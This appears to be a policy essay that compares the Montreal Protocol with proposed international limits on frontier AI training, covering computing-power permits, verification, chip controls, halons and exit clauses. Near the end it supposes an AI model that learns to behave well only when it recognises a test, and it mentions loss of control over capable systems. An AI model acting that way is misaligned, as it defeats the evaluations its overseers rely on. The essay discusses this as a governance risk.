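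In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the risk, "identifiable alternative technologies", and arrangements that made joining attractive to poorer countries. They add that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of organisation and has more immediate effects on competition. They suggest copying the scientific cooperation and the economic arrangements, but don't say what the alternative technology would be for AI.

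Replacing CFCs looks simple mainly in hindsight. In 1987 the substitute HFC-134a had no commercial plant, no settled lubricant and no lifetime toxicity results. In September 2024 Dlal marked the treaty's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. One reader replied that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because few plants made CFCs and replacing them was simple. Another answered that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so pausing them for a while wouldn't be that hard either. Both readers have a point about the small number of producers.

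Some writers would model an AI agreement on the 2015 Paris climate agreement rather than the Montreal Protocol. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) recommends the Paris Agreement's flexible, largely voluntary approach, partly because AI's output is hard to verify and software spreads easily. But that flexibility has drawbacks. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their latest climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The United States has also withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, rejoined and given notice that it will withdraw again, whereas no country has ever left the Montreal Protocol.

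*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares CFCs with pollution from AI data centres. This comparison is a closer fit, but it concerns a different problem.

Nuclear weapons are a more popular comparison for AI than ozone. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear comparison. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is largely in private hands. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison more useful, because we can learn from why a successful policy would fail for AI. The differences between ozone and AI could be useful in the same way.

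### The argument from ozone to AI

Someone who wants to use the ozone case to justify limiting AI before safety methods exist needs four premises:

1. Governments limited CFCs before cheap substitutes existed.
2. The limits caused companies to develop the substitutes.
3. Limits on AI would have the same effect on safety methods.
4. Governments could make limits on AI credible enough for companies to act on them.

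The easiest claim to defend is that governments committed to the phase-out before substitutes were ready. When they promised in 1990 to end CFCs, nobody was yet making the substitute HFC-134a commercially, and its toxicity tests were unfinished. The 1987 treaty is a weaker example, because UNEP's experts later found that countries could have met its limits with existing methods. In both cases, though, the expected wait for substitutes was a matter of years. DuPont had estimated in 1986 that it would be about five years. The closest estimate among the AI proposals comes from Scher and colleagues, who think a halt might last decades.

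The claim that the treaty caused companies to develop substitutes is mostly right, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Dugoua found that patenting on the substitutes more than doubled after the treaty, but companies already knew about HFC-134a and had shelved it because it was expensive. Chemists had identified every molecule in her study by the end of 1988. Her results therefore show that limits can get companies to finish work they already know how to start, but not that a limit will produce a solution when nobody has a candidate. The best test of that in the ozone record is halon in aircraft cargo holds, which still has no approved replacement after more than 30 years of restrictions.

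Most of the disagreement is about whether safety research would respond in the same way. There is a good case that it would. AI companies compete mainly on what their models can do, and a safer design that costs more or does less will lose customers. Hausenloy and colleagues call this disadvantage a "safety tax". DuPont made much the same complaint about CFC substitutes in 1986. If governments allowed a company to train a stronger model only once it had a working safety method, that method would become one of the most valuable things the company could own. A halt would also give researchers more time. In his 2025 talk on a draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that some plans for winning the AI race leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

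But money helps most when people know what they are looking for. In 1986 a chemist could write down the formula of HFC-134a and list most of the remaining jobs: find a way to make it, test whether it was toxic and develop an oil to go with it. AI researchers can't write a list like that for safety methods. Finke describes some of the closest approaches:

- Researchers could extract the algorithms a model has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements.
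- They could identify all the concepts that a model uses internally and show that these explain what it does.
- They could show that determined attackers can't get harmful answers out of a model.

Many developers treat mathematical proof as unworkable, and Finke doesn't think any of the three would be enough by itself. He suggests that a period of limits would show how they affect safety research. That is a reason to try limits, but it gives governments much less confidence than they could have in HFC-134a by 1990.

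The fourth premise matters because a company that expects a limit to lapse will wait for that to happen. The Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to its design, including binding schedules and trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Similar measures might work for AI because most advanced chips come from very few places. Scher thinks roughly three factories worldwide make the main component, though he calls this speculative.

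The pressure to break an AI agreement would probably be greater than the pressure to break the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only those two countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. Governments also change their minds. Grey and Segerie note, for example, that after President Trump took office, he revoked the 2023 American order that made companies share safety information about powerful models.

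The pressure to cheat on an agreement depends on who would suffer from the cheating. The EPA estimated that limiting CFCs was well worth the cost to the United States even if no other country joined, so Americans had little to gain by breaking the treaty. Scher similarly argues that a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control will be among the victims, whereas nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its rivals. Governments would have a selfish reason to keep an AI agreement if they believed this about the next generation of models, and not just about some distant one. But even AI researchers disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything.

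### Condition by condition

The table compares the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol with those for AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Tonnes made and traded | Computing power, which buys more capability every year |
| Candidates | Many known since the 1930s | Several lines of research, none sufficient |
| Test of readiness | Established toxicity trials | No agreed test |
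| Producers | Few, and some could sell the substitutes | Few, but AI is the main business of several |
| Partial first step | Every tonne avoided helped | Reduces some risks, may only delay others |
| Trade penalties | No CFC trade with countries outside | Chip controls are possible |
| Exemptions | Small amounts did limited harm | One exempt project could be the dangerous one |
| Reviews | At least every four years | Needed at least yearly |

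The ozone case most resembles AI in that governments have something measurable to limit. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a study of how countries might cooperate on geoengineering, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its limits on production and consumption. Countries could measure those directly, whereas they might have argued endlessly over the thickness of the ozone layer. Baxter, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls computing power today's equivalent because it depends on expensive hardware that comes from a few places. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests tradable permits for computing power, with random audits and rising penalties.

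The drawback is that a permit for a given amount of computing power would allow more capability every year. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys the same amount of ozone whichever year a factory makes it, so the treaty could give it a fixed weight of 1.0.

Cheating would also be harder to detect. Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 because the gas escaped into air they were already sampling. A training run releases nothing so distinctive, but it uses electricity. Scher says one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a medium-sized or large town. Inspectors could probably find a site that large, but he is much less sure they could find small ones.

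The lack of an agreed test is a bigger problem. Producers of CFC substitutes competed fiercely, but they could all accept the same toxicity results. Finke wants any condition for relaxing AI limits to reflect the real risk and to let everyone tell when developers have met it, but he notes that these goals generally conflict. A council of experts could weigh all the evidence, but governments might not accept its judgement. A fixed test is easier to check, but companies would work hard to pass it whether or not their models became safer.

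A 2025 experiment that Finke describes shows how much test results can depend on the testers. Well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to trick a protected model into giving harmful answers. They succeeded in many cases, but nobody found a way to get answers to all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Toxicity trials could also miss things, but a rat's response to HFC-134a didn't depend on the toxicologist's ingenuity.

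CFCs and AI both have few producers, but the producers' interests differ. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it hoped to sell their replacements. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except AI. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. This compares sales with a company's value, and DuPont's own figure for CFC sales was only $3 billion, but AI is clearly a far larger business. An AI company could still gain from a limit, as DuPont hoped to, if it had the only safety method that regulators accepted, because only it could sell new models. It would have good reason to support the limit and to lobby for a test that suited its method.

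A modest first step is less obviously useful for AI than it was for CFCs. Chlorine builds up in the stratosphere, so halving emissions slowed the damage even before anyone agreed to end them. Suppose governments halved the computing power that companies could use to train a model. If training efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year, as Patel and Han's results imply, it would cancel the cut in about 13 months. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and on that view slowing down only delays reaching the edge. But a 13-month delay could be valuable if researchers used it well. Many of the dangers are also less like a cliff. Each tonne of CFCs avoided preserved a little ozone, and delaying models that help with cyberattacks similarly gives hospitals and banks more time to fix their software.

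Trade penalties could work through chips, since a country that stayed outside an agreement might be unable to buy them. The draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also includes sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those fail, allows limited cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol doesn't authorize attacks and didn't need to, because one country outside the treaty could do only limited damage to the ozone layer. Scientists took about five years to expose the illegal CFC-11 production, and the ozone layer kept recovering. MIRI believes that one AI project anywhere could kill everyone, so its agreement can tolerate almost no cheating.

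For the same reason, exemptions would be more dangerous in an AI agreement than they were in the Montreal Protocol. The last exemptions for inhalers were too small to make much difference to ozone. An exemption that allowed an army to train one very powerful model could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. Governments could more safely exempt certain kinds of system. Hausenloy and colleagues would leave alone most current AI, including systems for medical imaging and fraud detection.

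### Four-year reviews and fast-moving AI

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and took another three to agree to end CFCs. Apart from the scale of the risk, Finke considers speed the crucial difference between the two cases, because ozone loss was slow and roughly steady while AI development is fast and exponential. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and left the limits for later. Because AI is moving faster, Finke would reverse that order, setting limits first and then giving a new organisation up to five years to work out when to relax them.

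He also bases the notice period for leaving the agreement on the speed of construction. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about four months, so a longer notice period might let a country outside the agreement overtake one that was waiting to leave. Even an adjustment, the quicker way to change the Montreal Protocol, can take more than a year from expert review to new limits, and a new AI model could be out of date by then.

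Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, thinks that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis, such as a failure of the financial system or the loss of control over an AI system. It recommends drafting agreements in advance, noting that the United States had a complete draft on HFCs years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment. Early drafting would shorten the diplomacy, but it wouldn't produce a safety method any sooner. Waiting for a crisis is also riskier for AI than it was for ozone, because the ozone hole gave governments a warning and time to respond, and some AI failures might not.

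Others want governments to act before that. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged them to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. By early December, the United States and China had reached only a few understandings, most of them spoken.

### If the method never arrives

If the substitutes for CFCs had come late, users would still have had choices. EPA's worst case was an extra $50 a kilogram, or roughly $50 more to refill a car's air conditioner. Drivers could have paid it, bought recycled coolant or gone without air conditioning. Governments might have postponed the deadline for a few uses, as they did for inhalers, and kept it for the rest.

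Suppose instead that governments ban AI training above some limit in 2027, and that by 2032 nobody can show that a stronger model would be safe. The halt might continue. The harm would be smaller than it might seem, because people could keep using the models they already had, but they would miss whatever benefits better models might have brought. Baxter raises this objection to his own proposal, noting that if superintelligence could cure diseases, delaying it would prolong suffering. Scher and colleagues accept that loss, and in their view the agreement is working even if the halt lasts for decades because nobody has solved the problem.

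A halt on AI would probably get harder to maintain over time. CFC substitutes became cheaper, so most users had less and less reason to go back to CFCs. Under a halt on AI, chips and algorithms would probably keep improving, even if more slowly. Training a forbidden model in secret would become cheaper each year, and the reward for being first might grow.

A second possibility is that governments relax the limit without a method, either openly or by accepting a weaker test under pressure from companies that want to resume. American strawberry growers obtained their exemptions for methyl bromide in much this way, by arguing that the alternatives weren't good enough. Finke's plan may have the same weakness. The parties would have five years to agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits. If they couldn't, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end, so a government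 that wanted to end it might only have to keep disagreeing. Finke is trying to avoid the opposite danger, that an unelected body keeps limits in place after most governments have stopped believing in them.

The third possibility is that a member breaks or leaves the agreement. Finke's survey of earlier treaties gives several examples: the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, North Korea left the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty. None of the treaties he examined, including the Montreal Protocol, set out conditions under which its work would be finished. This hardly matters for ozone, because a permanent ban on CFCs is a very small burden once everyone has a substitute. A halt on AI would remain a burden for as long as it lasted, so its members would keep asking when it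 would end.

### Why halons are the nearest parallel

Halons are the closest parallel to AI, because governments agreed to end their production when nobody had a substitute and experts couldn't agree on a timetable. New production in developed countries still stopped on schedule, and users got by on old stocks, other kinds of fire protection and less waste. A limit therefore doesn't always have to wait for a replacement.

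Existing AI models resemble the stock of halons, because people could keep using them under a ban on making more. AI is easier in one respect. Airlines will probably run short of halon in the 2030s, but nobody would run out of an existing model, because it doesn't leak away and people can copy it as often as they like. However, a comfortable supply can weaken the search for something better, as recycled halon may have done for aircraft makers. If everyone were content with existing models, an AI halt might last a long time without producing a safety method.

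The parallel fails because a country could gain much more by cheating on an AI agreement. Secretly making halon would only have given it more of a chemical for putting out fires. The armed forces could give up their claim to new halon partly because a rival with a fresh supply was no threat to them. They would be much less willing to give up stronger AI if they suspected that a rival was developing it. The halon case therefore supports the idea that a ban can come before a replacement, but it is little evidence of whether rival powers would comply with a ban.

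### Methods that pass today's tests

CFCs were themselves once a safer replacement for older refrigerants. They passed the tests of their time, which checked for toxicity and flammability, but no one thought to check what they would do in the stratosphere. Grey and Segerie use CFCs as an example of an accident in which well-meaning people cause harm they didn't foresee. HFCs are different because experts had published estimates of how much they would warm the climate before most factories adopted them.

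A safety method for AI could go wrong in two ways. Developers might train a model until it passed every test, then find that it had learned to behave well only when it recognised a test. Or they might accept a known side effect. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that research on safer designs could reveal ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. If those methods became known, other developers could use them to make the largest models much more powerful. Hatz describes a study of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

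Governments need not wait for a perfect AI safety method. Waiting for something better than HFC-134a would probably have caused more warming than using it, and when the harm from HFCs grew, governments had time to amend the treaty. For the same reasons, imperfect safety methods may be worth adopting where mistakes are gradual and people can correct them. Much fraud, faulty advice and small-scale misuse probably meets those conditions.

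The ozone comparison might not cover the loss of control over a very capable AI system. Raising the limit on AI capabilities in small steps would help, because a flawed safety method might then fail first on a weaker model that people could still switch off. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so advanced that nobody could recover from a failure, so a method could pass every earlier step without being tested on those problems.
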